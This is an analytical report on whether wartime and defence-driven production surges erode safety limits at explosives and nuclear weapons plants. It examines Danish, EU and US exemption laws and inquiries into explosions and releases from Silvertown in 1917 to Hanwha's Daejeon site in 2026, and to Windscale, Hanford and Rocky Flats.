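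The head of the Danish subsidiary, Vyacheslav Bondarchuk, described the approval process in UNN's *So that the worms would not be stressed*. The company sent fuel samples to laboratories in Sweden and elsewhere to find out what a fire or sabotage would do, and received confirmation of the product's classification in March 2026. The Danish authorities approved the design in mid-July, and construction of the new building, with walls 90 cm thick, began at once. Bondarchuk found the waste permit the hardest to get, although the plant should produce only about 5 kg of propellant residue a day. The company also changed its foundations to avoid harming a rare worm, even though the order had permanently waived the assessment of protected species. This is the company's own account, and the company has an interest in appearing careful. If the account is accurate, the authorities and the company were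 doing more than the order required.

By late August 2026 the first stage was under construction. Terekh said the plant would make fuel for at least 800 missiles a year, and for more than 4,100 if it had the orders and ran around the clock. She added that making fuel for the company's larger FP-9 missile would require a political decision, new permits, another building and stronger security, according to UNN's *The Fire Point plant in Denmark will be able to produce fuel*.

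At Vojens, the government openly relaxed many limits, but at least one held, which caused a year's delay and cost perhaps €100 million. That limit may have been easier to insist on in 2026 than it would be later, because no army yet depended on the plant's output and the company was paying for the construction.

### A deadline for the authority in the European Union

The EU's Defence Readiness Omnibus is a package of laws meant to speed up arms production and procurement. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the package's rules on permits. Negotiators agreed on the text in May 2026 and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 17 June, but it has not yet been formally adopted.

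The authorities get 42 working days to decide on all the permits a defence project needs, including those to build, expand and operate a factory. That is a little over eight weeks, about the same as the 60 days originally proposed. They can extend this at most twice if they need more time to assess exceptional risks that a project poses to workers, the public or the environment. The total may not exceed 102 working days, or about 20 weeks.

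The deadline period starts only when the application is complete, meaning the company has already supplied its environmental report and any other required assessments. The contact office has 14 working days to check whether the application is complete. The months Fire Point spent testing its propellant would therefore probably not count toward the deadline.

If the deadline passes without an answer, the law treats the permits as granted. The contact office then has eight working days to tell the company and, where relevant, to specify the conditions that apply. People affected can challenge the permit. It is unclear how the authority would set a site-specific condition, such as the maximum amount of explosive a building may hold, if it had not finished the assessment needed to set it.

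The text does not mention major-hazard sites or exclude them from automatic approval, so an explosives works could receive its permits this way. Within 12 months of the regulation's entry into force, countries may pass a law that lets authorities block automatic approval for a particular project. But the authority must show with verifiable evidence, before the permit deadline, that the project raises a grave risk to human health or national security. An office with enough staff to do this could usually have decided the application as well, so the opt-out helps overloaded offices least.

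According to the regulation's explanatory recitals, other EU law continues to apply. A plant with an automatic permit should therefore still have to meet the Seveso directive, and inspectors could act against it if it did not. But if a permit office has too few staff to finish its checks in time, the company can go ahead anyway and the neighbours bear the risk, whereas under an ordinary procedure the company would have to wait.

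When a company wants to modify or extend an existing factory, the authority may also decide that the current permit is enough, provided that the change does not affect environmental, health and safety standards. Many scale-ups will be changes of this kind, so whether the current permit is enough will often depend on how authorities judge the effect of a larger output on safety.

Countries must report every year how many permits they grant, including those granted automatically, and the European Commission must evaluate the system by the end of 2028. The annual figures will show how often authorities miss the deadline, but not how safe the resulting plants are.

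### Defence exemptions from chemicals law

EU countries could already exempt substances from REACH, the main EU chemicals law, for defence reasons, but only "in specific cases for certain substances". A companion text on defence readiness, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), drops that restriction and lets countries allow exemptions for substances "where necessary in the interests of defence". It makes a similar change to the law on classifying and labelling chemicals, which also covers explosive articles.

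Each government decides for itself what is necessary. The new REACH clause sets no time limit on an exemption and does not require the government to publish it. REACH governs the registration and restriction of chemicals, so an exemption could allow a plant to keep using a toxic solvent that other industries had to give up. An exemption would not change the required distance between an explosives building and a house. Under the recitals, governments should maintain a high level of protection for health and the environment, but the exemption clause does not state how.

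EU institutions justify the package by citing the threat from Russia and the need to make good use of up to €800 billion in defence investment over four years. They also argue that different national procedures slow cross-border supply chains. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, objects that the EU has used the language of simplification to weaken safeguards with little parliamentary scrutiny. Its main concern is that governments will lose track of exported weapons, so its criticism is less about factory safety.

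### What a US president can order and excuse

In the United States, the power to demand output and the power to relax safety limits come from different laws. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can issue priority orders for national defence and allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

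The act does not suspend any safety rule. Under the regulations for priority orders, a company that cannot deliver by the requested date must offer the earliest date it can meet. A plant already working at its licensed limit can therefore lawfully deliver late instead of exceeding the limit.

Section 707 of the US Defense Production Act may weaken a company's reason to stay within its safety limits. It protects the company from damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Suppose a plant exceeds its limit to fill a priority order for shells, and an explosion damages nearby houses. The company could argue that the breach resulted from the order. Its opponents would answer that the government had not ordered it to breach the limit and that it could have offered a later delivery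 date. If the company won, the neighbours would lose their claim against it, and the expected cost of a breach would fall. Congress gave most of the act's main powers an expiry date and has renewed them repeatedly, but this protection is permanent.

Environmental laws have their own exemption clauses. The Clean Air Act allows the president to exempt an industrial plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years after finding that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption serves national security. The president must report the exemption to Congress but does not need its approval, and can renew the exemption any number of times. On 17 July 2025 President Trump used this power to give certain chemical plants two extra years to comply with a 2024 rule on toxic emissions. He cited the country's need for a secure supply of chemicals and found that the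 technology was not available in practice. Critics point out that this conflicts with the Environmental Protection Agency's judgment, when it wrote the rule, that the controls were feasible.

Other clauses cover the government's own sites. Hazardous-waste law, for example, lets the president exempt a federal facility for a year at a time if doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the United States. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, from waste rules that would have required it to disclose classified information. Later presidents kept renewing the exemption, so the one-year limit did little to restrict it.

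### From the text to the factory floor

Legal texts are good evidence of governments openly relaxing safety limits, and they settle some disputes, such as whether Danish ministers can suspend substantive safety rules. They are poor evidence of danger, because a government may have the power to set limits aside but seldom use it, even over decades, and a plant may gradually exceed its limits in a country with no exemption clause.

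Vojens shows how much practice can differ from the text of an order. Anyone who read only the order would have expected a fast conversion of an old building, with little attention to protected species. Instead, the plant got a new building with thick walls, and its foundations were changed to protect a worm. Once the plant is running around the clock, practice could also turn out less careful than the order suggests, and the order gives no indication of how much perchlorate will stand beside the mixers on a night shift. Britain's 1910 exemption for TNT likewise gave no indication of how its factories would handle the explosive during the war a few years later.

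## What inquiries into munitions explosions found

### Silvertown and the missing law

Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 put explosives factories under planning and safety rules. The government exempted TNT in 1910, when there was no urgent demand for it. TNT does seem mild compared with gunpowder, since it explodes only under great heat or pressure. By 1915 the army was desperately short of shells, and the exemption let the government have TNT processed in places where the Act would have made it very hard to open an explosives factory.

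One of those places was Silvertown, a crowded industrial district in London's docks. According to History Workshop's *Silvertown a century on*, the chemical firm Brunner Mond had stopped making caustic soda there in 1912, leaving a fully equipped plant idle with about 3,000 people living nearby. Heritage Calling's *The Silvertown Tragedy* puts the nearest rows of workers' cottages 200 yards away. Today's US military standard would require more than three times that distance, about 2,000 ft, for the 53 tons of TNT that later exploded.

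Accounts differ on how much choice Brunner Mond had. According to London Museum's *Silvertown 1917*, the government ordered the plant to start work in 1915 and the company resisted. History Workshop writes that the company reluctantly agreed to a request from Lord Moulton, who ran the government's explosives supply. Brunner Mond wrote in 1923 that it had objected strongly and agreed only because the need was so urgent. Moulton's own explanation supports this, though the company had an obvious reason to write it after the explosion at its factory killed 73 people. Moulton knew the danger to civilians and said the government had in effect requisitioned the works because "we could see no other way of obtaining purifying works within the time". The company's chief chemist later recalled that he had expected the plant to blow up sooner or later, and that the Ministry of Munitions had told the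 company the TNT was worth the risk.

In 1915 TNT exploded at a plant in Ardeer, Scotland, killing one person. A committee that investigated the causes recommended ending the exemption from the law, but the government ignored the advice. Three weeks before the Silvertown explosion, a government safety inspection found metal tools, which can strike sparks, in the TNT building and TNT on the floor around a hopper. No regulation required the firm to keep grit off the floor.

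On the evening of 19 January 1917, a fire started on the upper levels, where workers melted the TNT to purify it. Four or five minutes later, the melting pot and the stored TNT exploded. The blast destroyed about 900 homes and damaged at least 60,000 buildings. Most of the dead were local residents, including babies.

The official inquiry took evidence from 36 experts and witnesses but could not establish how the fire began, because the two workers nearest the pot had died. It took sabotage seriously, since barrels of TNT often arrived broken after weeks in transit and nobody checked the contents before melting them. But it found no enemy agent and thought a spark from friction or impact more likely. It judged Silvertown a totally unsuitable place for such a factory and criticised Brunner Mond for negligence. It also listed 29 earlier fires and accidental detonations involving TNT, so the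 people running the industry already knew of the danger.

The public could not read the inquiry's report for forty years. History Workshop dates its release to 1957, which is very probably right, since London Museum and Heritage Calling both place it in the 1950s. Wartime censors had also kept the factory's name and location out of the newspapers, so people living beside other TNT works had no way to learn that an official inquiry had condemned a site like theirs.

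The scale-up is strongly linked to the deaths but only weakly to the fire. Moulton's explanation shows that the government put TNT beside houses to save time, and most of the victims lived in those houses. Haste does not explain the spark, because loose TNT and metal tools are signs of bad housekeeping, which a plant can have in any year, although an effective licensing system might have stopped it.

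After another TNT explosion killed more than 40 people at Hooley Hill, near Manchester, the Ministry of Munitions classed TNT as an explosive under the 1875 Act in August 1917. New factories would need a licence and rigorous checks. The government tightened this limit in the middle of a scale-up, while Britain was still fighting and still needed shells. The same ministry that wanted the output made the change, but only after two disasters.

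### Gretna and Chilwell

Two of the new munitions factories Britain built during the war help separate the effects of haste and location. HM Factory Gretna, a vast government works on the Solway coast at the border between England and Scotland, made cordite, the propellant that drives a shell out of the gun. The government spread the factory over several miles of thinly populated land, so that an explosion in one building would reach few neighbours. Gretna was part of the same wartime emergency as Silvertown, which shows that a government in a great hurry could still choose a remote site.

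Gretna could not have replaced Silvertown directly, because it made a different product and a works built from nothing takes longer to open than an idle chemical plant. Heritage Calling gives a similar reason for the early conversions, explaining that the ministry needed existing premises before it could design new ones. The choice in 1915 was between TNT soon at a bad site and TNT later at a better one. The inquiry's verdict on the site does not settle whether the delay would have caused more deaths at the front than the Silvertown explosion caused in London.

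In 1918 an explosion at Chilwell, a state-run factory in Nottinghamshire that filled shells with explosive, killed 134 workers and injured 250, according to London Museum. More people died than at Silvertown, where most of the dead were neighbours of the factory. Distance from houses could not have protected Chilwell's workers. The rule of August 1917 may not have helped either, because it required licences for future factories and Chilwell was already running.

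The scale-up explains why Chilwell existed and why so many people worked there. It does not by itself explain the explosion.

### Accurate Energetic Systems: inside its own limits

Accurate Energetic Systems (AES) makes explosives in McEwen, Tennessee, for military and civilian customers. At 7:47 a.m. on 10 October 2025, its Building 602 exploded, killing all 16 people inside. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, described the explosion in an interim update, *Fatal Explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems* (2026). Workers in the building melted TNT-based explosives in heated kettles and poured them by hand into tubes to make cast boosters, the charges that set off larger blasts in mining and demolition.

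AES's own limits for the building were 30,000 lb of explosive, 40 employees and 10 people present temporarily. That morning the building was within all of these limits, with about 24,600 lb of explosive and 16 people inside. About 23,000 lb of the explosive detonated or burned.

CBS News' *Dozens of safety violations found at Tennessee munitions factory* describes an inspection report in which the state regulator criticized the limits themselves. Officials wrote that AES had raised the limits on explosive, staff and visitors in Building 602 "without documented basis". They also found that AES kept far more explosive in the building, and exposed more people to it for longer, than safe and efficient work required.

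The CSB reports that AES set its 30,000 lb limit by working out the largest amount of explosives that surrounding buildings could tolerate at their distance. Army guidance cited by the CSB instead bases the limit on what is "required for the operation", meaning the smallest amount that keeps the work going. The difference matters most to the people inside the building, because none of them was likely to survive an explosion of either 24,600 lb or 30,000 lb.

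Some of the 16 people killed did not need to be near molten TNT. Ten were operators on the shift. The others were two operations managers, two supervisors, a maintenance technician who was probably working on the boiler, and a clerk who handled harmless goods on the warehouse side. The 2012 building also contained offices, a break room and a printing room. One operator was repacking boosters finished the day before because packing material had run short. Five night-shift workers had left in the previous 45 minutes, so more people could have died without any limit being exceeded.

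Building 602 had no sprinkler or deluge system. In August 2016, nine years before the explosion, the state fire marshal relaxed this safeguard by letting AES rely on fire cameras, smoke detectors and heat detectors instead. No evidence links that decision to a government order for more output. The CSB has not yet established whether a fire preceded the explosion, so it is unclear whether water would have helped.

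The board has not identified what set off the explosion, but its update describes some hazards. A blow with about the energy of a phone falling 2.5 ft can detonate molten TNT, and workers regularly found screws, bottle caps and rocks in the reclaimed military explosives they fed into the process. They sorted the material by eye and used magnets to catch iron and steel. These are possible causes, and the final report may identify a different one. In July 2026, CSB's *Accurate Energetic Systems Fatal Explosion*, the board's page for the case, still listed the investigation as ongoing.

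In April 2026 the regulator, Tennessee OSHA (2026), proposed penalties of $3,133,900 for 100 violations. Of that total, $3m was for 59 violations it classed as wilful, which means intentional disregard of the law or plain indifference to safety. The total is the largest in the agency's history, and the previous record was nearly $380,000. The agency states that it does not determine what caused an accident or who was at fault, and that its penalty formula ignores the number of deaths. Its findings are therefore good evidence that AES ran Building 602 badly, but they do not show what happened at 7:47.

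AES disputes the findings. Its chief executive, Wendell Stinson, told CBS News that they "do not represent the standard of safety we strive to achieve every day". This denial is rather general and does not address the charge that the company raised its limits without a documented reason.

Darren Richie, a lawyer for two of the families, blames defence demand. He points out that AES took a $120m Pentagon contract in 2025 and alleges that it was willing to sacrifice its workers for the money. The fine was small by comparison, at about 2.6% of the contract's value. But Building 602 was making commercial boosters that week, and it was the only building where AES made them. According to the CSB, it normally ran around the clock from Sunday to Friday, so that week's schedule was not a special effort to meet an order.

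An indirect link is still possible, because a large military contract could have taken experienced people or managers' attention away from the commercial side, or encouraged the company to push more through every building. Nobody has published evidence of this. The most useful document would be a dated record of each increase in the limits, because increases that followed the contract would support Richie's case, while increases from years earlier would badly weaken it. On the available evidence, the link to a scale-up is unproven and looks weak.

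Lax inspection is a better-supported explanation. WKMS's *Tennessee became the face of the nation's deadliest 21st century explosion* (2026) reports that Tennessee OSHA found violations at the site in 2019 and made no further safety inspection in the six years before the explosion. Federal regulators class explosives manufacturing as a "low hazard" industry, so plants like this one have not been a priority. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the families' lawsuits, which may bring out internal records that neither agency has released.

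### Hanwha Aerospace and the washing room

The arms maker Hanwha Aerospace produces propellant and other missile parts in Daejeon, South Korea. Explosions at the site in 2018, 2019 and 2026 killed 13 people in all. The last, on 1 June 2026, killed five workers and injured two in Building 56, where staff washed the equipment used to mix and pour rocket propellant.

This case has the best evidence of a rapid rise in hazardous work before an explosion. The evidence comes from routine workplace reports for 2021 to 2025 that a member of parliament obtained. Building 56 handled an average of 1,667 kg of propellant mixture a month in late 2023 and early 2024, and 36,000 kg a month throughout 2025, according to 박, in *'폭발사고' 한화에어로 세척실, 지난해 추진제 취급량 급증*. The number of cleaners fell from 12 in late 2021 to six in 2024 and five in late 2025. Based on six cleaners for the earlier period and five for 2025,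 the average load per cleaner rose from about 280 kg a month to 7,200 kg, a 26-fold increase.

The company moved the washing of its main equipment into Building 56 in 2024, so part of the increase is work that other buildings used to do. The declared figures also appear to be estimates rather than measured weights, because the average of 1,666.7 kg a month is exactly 20 tonnes a year and each value repeats unchanged from one half-year to the next. An increase is believable, but it may well not have been 26-fold.

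Published accounts do not mention a weight limit for the washing room, so it is impossible to say whether 36,000 kg a month broke a rule. A monthly total also does not show how much was in the room at once. If there was no limit, Building 56 may resemble Silvertown, where the most dangerous practice broke no rule. Managers planning for higher output could also easily overlook tool washing, because it sounds like a minor job next to making propellant.

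South Korea's arms exports boomed after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Defense export boom tests supply chain resilience* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes an industry source as saying that "meeting delivery deadlines is everything in this business". The customers are mostly governments whose contracts set delivery dates, so this counts as a government-driven scale-up even though no single state ordered it. But investigators have not published a cause for the June explosion. A link to the scale-up is plausible and better documented than at AES, but the evidence does not yet connect more propellant and fewer cleaners to the particular event that set off the blast.

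### A stop order during an export boom

After the June explosion, the labour authorities issued a partial stop order for the Daejeon site. Hanwha voluntarily announced a halt for safety inspections at all nine of its sites, as The Korea Times' *Hanwha Aerospace to suspend production lines after deadly explosion* (2026) reported. Within a week, the labour office had booked the chief executive, Sohn Jae-il, on suspicion of violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which can make company heads criminally liable for deaths at work. Booking makes a person a formal suspect but is not a charge or a conviction. The Korea Times' *Hanwha Aerospace CEO booked over deadly explosion at Daejeon factory* (2026) adds that the police opened a separate case.

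The order affected thirteen export projects, worth about 3.7 trillion won, that depended on products from Daejeon. Customers included Poland, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Hanwha expected deliveries to be several months to two years late, according to 세계일보's *K방산 핵심 경쟁력 ‘빠른 납기’ 차질 현실로*, and some customers might be able to cancel after six months. Parts of the South Korean military's own missile orders were also slipping by six months to more than a year.

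The authorities still kept the order in force for about six months. On 26 November, the labour office conditionally approved lifting it. Hanwha met the conditions, submitted the results on 30 November and gave that day as the date production resumed, according to 함 (2026), in *한화에어로스페이스, 6개월 만에 대전사업장 생산재개 예정일 확정... 승인 조건 이행*.

The site had already been running at about 20% of its normal rate since 10 September, in what the company described as a trial operation to check safety. This may not have broken the order, which covered only part of the site, but the stoppage was less complete than the formal date suggests.

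Daejeon is good evidence that a stop order can hold while several governments are waiting for the product. It is weaker evidence that an authority would stop a plant before an accident, because an order is much easier to defend after five deaths than when it rests on an inspector's judgment.

An earlier stoppage shows that a government can halt a firm's production and also penalise it for delivering late. In 2019 the labour authorities suspended operations for about 181 days after a fire at what the Korea Times describes as another Hanwha plant. Deliveries of fuzes and explosive charges ran late, and the state's arms-buying agency deducted about 9.87 billion won in damages. Hanwha went to court, arguing that a government order had caused the delay. If such deductions stand, they make a stop order a stronger deterrent. But they also give a firm that has stopped to make its plant safe a reason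 to restart as soon as it is allowed to.

The pressure on Hanwha will probably grow now that the order has ended. While Daejeon was down, the company replaced about a quarter of the lost output by running its Boeun plant harder, which moved some of the hazardous work there. Daejeon has already had three fatal explosions, and Hanwha plans to return it to full production by mid-2027 and then scale it up further, to as much as 120% of the old rate, to clear the backlog.

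### Radford: breaches before the war

The recent record of the Radford Army Ammunition Plant in Virginia concerns pollution rather than a fatal blast. The Army owns the plant and the arms company BAE Systems runs it. It is the only US producer of certain propellants for artillery and missiles, so the Pentagon relies heavily on it when it wants more ammunition. The war with Iran raised demand for ammunition in 2026, and *The Pentagon needs more ammo for the Iran war* (Kehrt, 2026) reported on how the Army's ageing factories have affected nearby towns.

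Environmental permits set the limits at Radford, and the plant has broken them for years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled a case over air, water and hazardous-waste rules in July 2017 (*In the Matter of*, 2017). A second settlement later that year also covered the reporting of toxic chemicals. State regulators penalised the plant in 2023 and cited it again in 2024 for discharging too much pollution into the New River, according to UA.News' *More than 1,500 gallons of chemicals leaked after flooding in Virginia*. The EPA also placed BAE under a clean-air compliance order, which it closed in September 2025, according to the EPA's *BAE Systems Ordnance Systems Inc., Radford Army Ammunition Plant*.

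All of this happened before the 2026 war, so wartime demand cannot have caused it. The flood that followed Hurricane Helene in 2024 had nothing to do with production targets either. It washed away more than a dozen chemical containers, and the military took several weeks to tell residents. Three of the containers were still missing two years later.

Radford's monopoly may explain why the breaches continue. The plant has kept running through settlements, penalties and a compliance order. Closing it would cut off the only domestic supply of some propellants, so its operator can expect to pay for breaches and keep the plant open.

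The Army says it is spending money on the problem, but much of the work is years from completion and the demand for ammunition is immediate. A spokeswoman, Justine Barati, said the Army would not sacrifice the safety of workers and neighbours for production targets, and cited an $18bn programme to modernise its plants by 2038. WVTF's *New report highlights history of environmental violations at Radford arsenal* (2022) reported that the deputy to the commander at Radford said in 2022 that a $145m waste incinerator, due by 2026, would nearly end the open burning of hazardous waste. In September 2025 officials were still describing the reduction of open burning as a future plan, according to the U.S. Army's *Radford Army Ammunition Plant highlights environmental progress*.

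### Plants that did not explode

Except for Radford and Gretna, every plant described so far is known mainly because it exploded. Inquiries examine plants where something went wrong, so they provide almost no evidence of how many others faced the same demand and kept to their limits.

This can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. A government asks 1,000 plants to expand, and 26 of them explode over some years. Inquiries find that 20 of the 26 had broken a safety limit. Two very different situations would produce that result.

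| | Breaches are dangerous | Breaches make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that breach a limit | 400 | 770 |
| Plants that keep to their limits | 600 | 230 |
| Chance of explosion for a plant in breach | 5% | 2.6% |
| Chance of explosion for a plant within its limits | 1% | 2.6% |
| Explosions at plants in breach | 20 | 20 |
| Explosions at plants within their limits | 6 | 6 |
| Share of inquiries that find a breach | 77% | 77% |

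However carefully the investigators worked, their 26 inquiry reports could not distinguish between two situations. In the first, most limits held, and breaking one multiplied the risk of an explosion by five. In the second, most limits failed, but this did not raise the risk. The reports also could not establish whether the government's demand caused the breaches, because that requires a comparison with plants that had ordinary orders.

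Inquiries can also understate how well safety limits work. An effective limit makes an explosion smaller or keeps people away from it, and an explosion that hurts nobody seldom gets a public inquiry. A remote site like Gretna's could have prevented many deaths without anyone recording that distance was the reason.

Records kept whether or not a plant explodes would be better evidence. EPA records show that every Army facility that makes, tests or stores weapons components broke environmental rules in the past five years, according to UA.News. That supports Rasmussen's warning against reading much into a broken rule, at least for environmental rules. Hanwha's workplace reports are also promising, because its staff recorded the figures before anyone knew which building would explode. The same reports from its other eight sites would show whether the washing room was unusual or cleaners at every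 site were handling far more propellant.

Such a comparison is much harder to make for American explosives plants, because regulators gave them low priority for inspection and may have no record of a plant that exceeded its limits without having an accident.

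## What nuclear weapons archives show

Governments ran nuclear weapons plants themselves or hired contractors to run them. They kept extensive records on the plants secret for decades, but some are now open. These records cover ordinary years as well as accidents, so they document risks that officials discussed and accepted before anything went wrong. Most of these plants made plutonium, the metal at the core of most nuclear weapons. A reactor produces it by bombarding uranium with neutrons, and a chemical plant then dissolves the used fuel to extract it.

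### Stored energy at Windscale

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to supply plutonium for a first bomb test in 1952. Each was a block of graphite with channels that held about 70,000 cartridges of uranium in finned aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the air then left through a chimney 120 m tall. If a cartridge burst, the air could carry its contents up the chimney and into the atmosphere.

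Graphite slows neutrons down, which keeps the reaction going, but the neutrons also knock carbon atoms out of position. The displaced atoms hold energy and release it as heat when they slip back. Windscale's graphite normally ran too cool for the atoms to slip back, so the energy built up. The designers had not allowed for this, and in 1952 one of the reactors heated up unexpectedly while it was shut down.

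From then on the operators had to anneal the graphite at intervals. They shut the reactor down, turned off the fans and restarted it at low power until the graphite was warm enough for some atoms to move back into place. This released heat that warmed the graphite nearby, and the release was supposed to spread through the whole block. Staff then cooled it with air. If some pockets did not release their energy, the operators could heat the reactor again.

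On 7 October 1957 the operators began the ninth anneal of Pile 1, the first reactor. The next morning they thought the energy release was dying out, so they heated the reactor again. On 10 October they found fuel burning in the channels, and on 11 October they put the fire out by pumping in water and cutting off the air.

### What the demand for material used up

Windscale's managers began giving up safety margins before the reactor reached full power. In 1950 they decided to trim the aluminium fins on the fuel cartridges because the metal absorbed neutrons the reactor needed. The timetable was too tight to send the cartridges back to the fuel works, so staff trimmed the fins on site, according to Lowry (2017). The fins carried heat into the air, so trimming them also reduced the cooling surface.

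The larger change came after 1954, when the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb and wanted to test it before a possible international ban. The programme needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, which Windscale made by putting cartridges of lithium-magnesium alloy in the reactor. Magnesium burns fiercely, and later cartridges held more alloy with less aluminium around it. The lithium also absorbed neutrons, so the managers compensated with slightly enriched uranium. They had also recently lengthened the interval between anneals, which reduced the number of shutdowns but let more energy build up between them.

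The operators could see little of the result because their temperature sensors were placed for normal running, and during an anneal the hottest graphite was elsewhere. They also lacked a full set of written instructions for annealing. Windscale therefore had few written limits to break, and its managers mostly used up safety margins that had never been written down.

A committee under Sir William Penney investigated within days. It interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The transcript of the evidence runs to 234 pages, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*. The committee concluded that the second heating had come too soon and too fast and had probably burst a uranium cartridge. It also criticised the instruments and the organisation of the works, but did not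 list the demand for plutonium and tritium as a cause. Penney was poorly placed to blame that demand, because he ran the laboratory that designed Britain's bombs and was waiting for the tritium.

The government kept Penney's report secret until 1988 and published its own account in a white paper, which criticised some of the Windscale staff. At the time of the fire, the government was in delicate negotiations with the United States, according to IOP Publishing's *journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's atomic programme, contradicted the white paper in *Windscale 1957* after long access to the closed papers, according to Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out*. She described an overstretched organisation using the reactors for work they had not been designed for, because the weapons programme demanded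 it.

Arnold also concluded that the exact cause of the fire remained unclear. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it may have started in a uranium cartridge or in one that was making tritium. A tritium cartridge would have been in the reactor because of the hydrogen bomb programme, whereas if a uranium cartridge failed, the programme only made the conditions worse. The archives are strong evidence that military demand reduced the safety margins, but they don't settle what part it played in starting the fire.

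### What escaped

One safety measure at Windscale was installed despite the hurry. The physicist Sir John Cockcroft recommended filters for the chimneys in case the fuel caught fire. Nobody acted on his advice until late in construction, so builders had to put the filters on top of the finished chimneys, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) credits the filters with preventing a radiological disaster. That is probably fair for the radioactive dust, but much of the iodine got through.

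The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024). One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and children get it mainly from milk. Officials banned local milk contaminated above a limit meant to keep a child's thyroid dose under 200 milligray (mGy), and farmers poured about three million litres down the drains. The highest dose measured in a child was 160 mGy, but later estimates for children who drank local milk go up to 360 mGy, which is over the 200 mGy the ban was meant to prevent.

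One researcher tentatively estimated from the total dose across Europe that the iodine would cause about 60 cases of thyroid cancer, eight of them in the affected parts of Cumbria, the county around the site. A newer risk factor raises both numbers by a third. Other radioactive substances also escaped, and estimates that include them and other cancers range from a few dozen deaths to a hundred or more. Nobody has counted the cases, and all of these figures come from multiplying small doses by large populations.

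McNally and colleagues looked for thyroid cancers caused by the fire. Among 4,709 people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated parts of Cumbria, they found five cases between 1981 and 2020. At the rate in the rest of the county, there would have been about seven. The ratio of the two rates is 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.56, so the result is consistent with no effect but also with an increase of about half. Any harm from the fire was too small for this method to detect. The study could not include cancers from before 1981, when the registers were less complete.

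### Hanford's discharges

The United States made most of its early plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state. In 1945, the plant dissolved fuel within weeks of taking it out of the reactor. Storing the fuel for another 40 days would have cut the amount of iodine-131 by a factor of 32, because it loses half its radioactivity every eight days, but those running the wartime programme did not want to wait. According to a later reconstruction, Hanford released about 685,000 curies (25,000 TBq) of the iodine from 1944 to 1947, roughly fourteen times the release from Windscale.

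The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the weapons plants from the Army in 1947. Under the AEC, Hanford stored its fuel for longer and added filters, and its iodine releases fell while plutonium production rose. An agency responsible for both production and safety could evidently tighten a limit during an expansion, at least when the remedy was cheap and did not reduce output for long.

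The Hanford plant also ignored the limit deliberately. In December 1949 it dissolved about a ton of fuel after only 16 days of storage, without the usual treatment of the gases, because the US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The experiment, known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of iodine over farms and towns. Residents knew nothing about it until 1986, when the Energy Department released 19,000 pages of old Hanford documents under public pressure.

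Radioactive discharges to water were harder to control than those to air. Hanford's early reactors took cooling water from the Columbia River, passed it through the core once and returned it after a short stay in a basin. The AEC raised the reactors' power from the 250 megawatts they were designed for to around 2,000. This put more radioactivity into the river, and the larger flow of cooling water left less time for the radioactivity to decay in the basins. No filter could fix that without slowing the reactors, and the AEC accepted the discharges for years.

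Liquid waste from the chemical plants went into underground tanks, some of which leaked. In 1973 one tank lost about 115,000 gallons over several weeks. Staff recorded the falling level during the leak, but nobody reviewed the readings soon enough to act on them.

The health evidence from Hanford is about as inconclusive as that from Windscale. A federally funded study of 3,440 people who had lived near the plant as children found no link between their estimated iodine dose and thyroid disease. But the researchers had to reconstruct what each person ate and drank decades earlier, which made a modest effect hard to detect.

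### Fires at Rocky Flats

The plutonium from Hanford went to Rocky Flats, near Denver. Starting in 1952, a contractor, Dow Chemical, shaped it there into pits, the hollow cores of nuclear weapons. Plutonium shavings can catch fire by themselves in air. Workers handled the metal through gloves in sealed boxes, many of which had flammable plastic windows.

On 11 September 1957, plutonium ignited in one of these boxes. The fire spread to the building's exhaust filters, which were also flammable, and smoke carrying plutonium escaped through the stack. The contractor and the AEC told the public very little about it.

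Twelve years later the same thing happened on a larger scale. By then the plant had installed plastic and pressed-wood shielding around the boxes, which lowered workers' radiation doses but gave a fire much more to burn. The boxes formed one long production line without proper fire breaks, and most of the building had no sprinklers because water around plutonium can start a nuclear chain reaction. On 11 May 1969 a fire spread along the line and came close to breaching the roof. Firefighters used water despite the risk and stopped it.

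The second fire is better evidence about the AEC than the first. In 1957 the agency could say that it had misjudged the hazard. By 1969 it had known about plutonium fires for over a decade, and the plant had had many smaller ones since 1957. Dow and the AEC had still kept the line running in a building that could not safely contain a large fire. Part of the reason was a conflict between two kinds of safety, which a regulator with no interest in output would also have faced. But an outside regulator could have demanded fire breaks or a slower line, and in 1969 nobody outside the agency had the power to do that. After the fire, the AEC paid for sprinklers and for boxes filled with inert gas.

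Criminal law eventually did more to stop the plant than either fire. In 1984 a federal court ruled, over the Energy Department's objections, that hazardous-waste law applied to the department's weapons plants. On 6 June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats for evidence of environmental crime. Pit production stopped there that year and never resumed. In March 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor at the time of the search, pleaded guilty to ten offences, including storing hazardous waste without a permit and polluting local creeks, and agreed to pay $18.5m.

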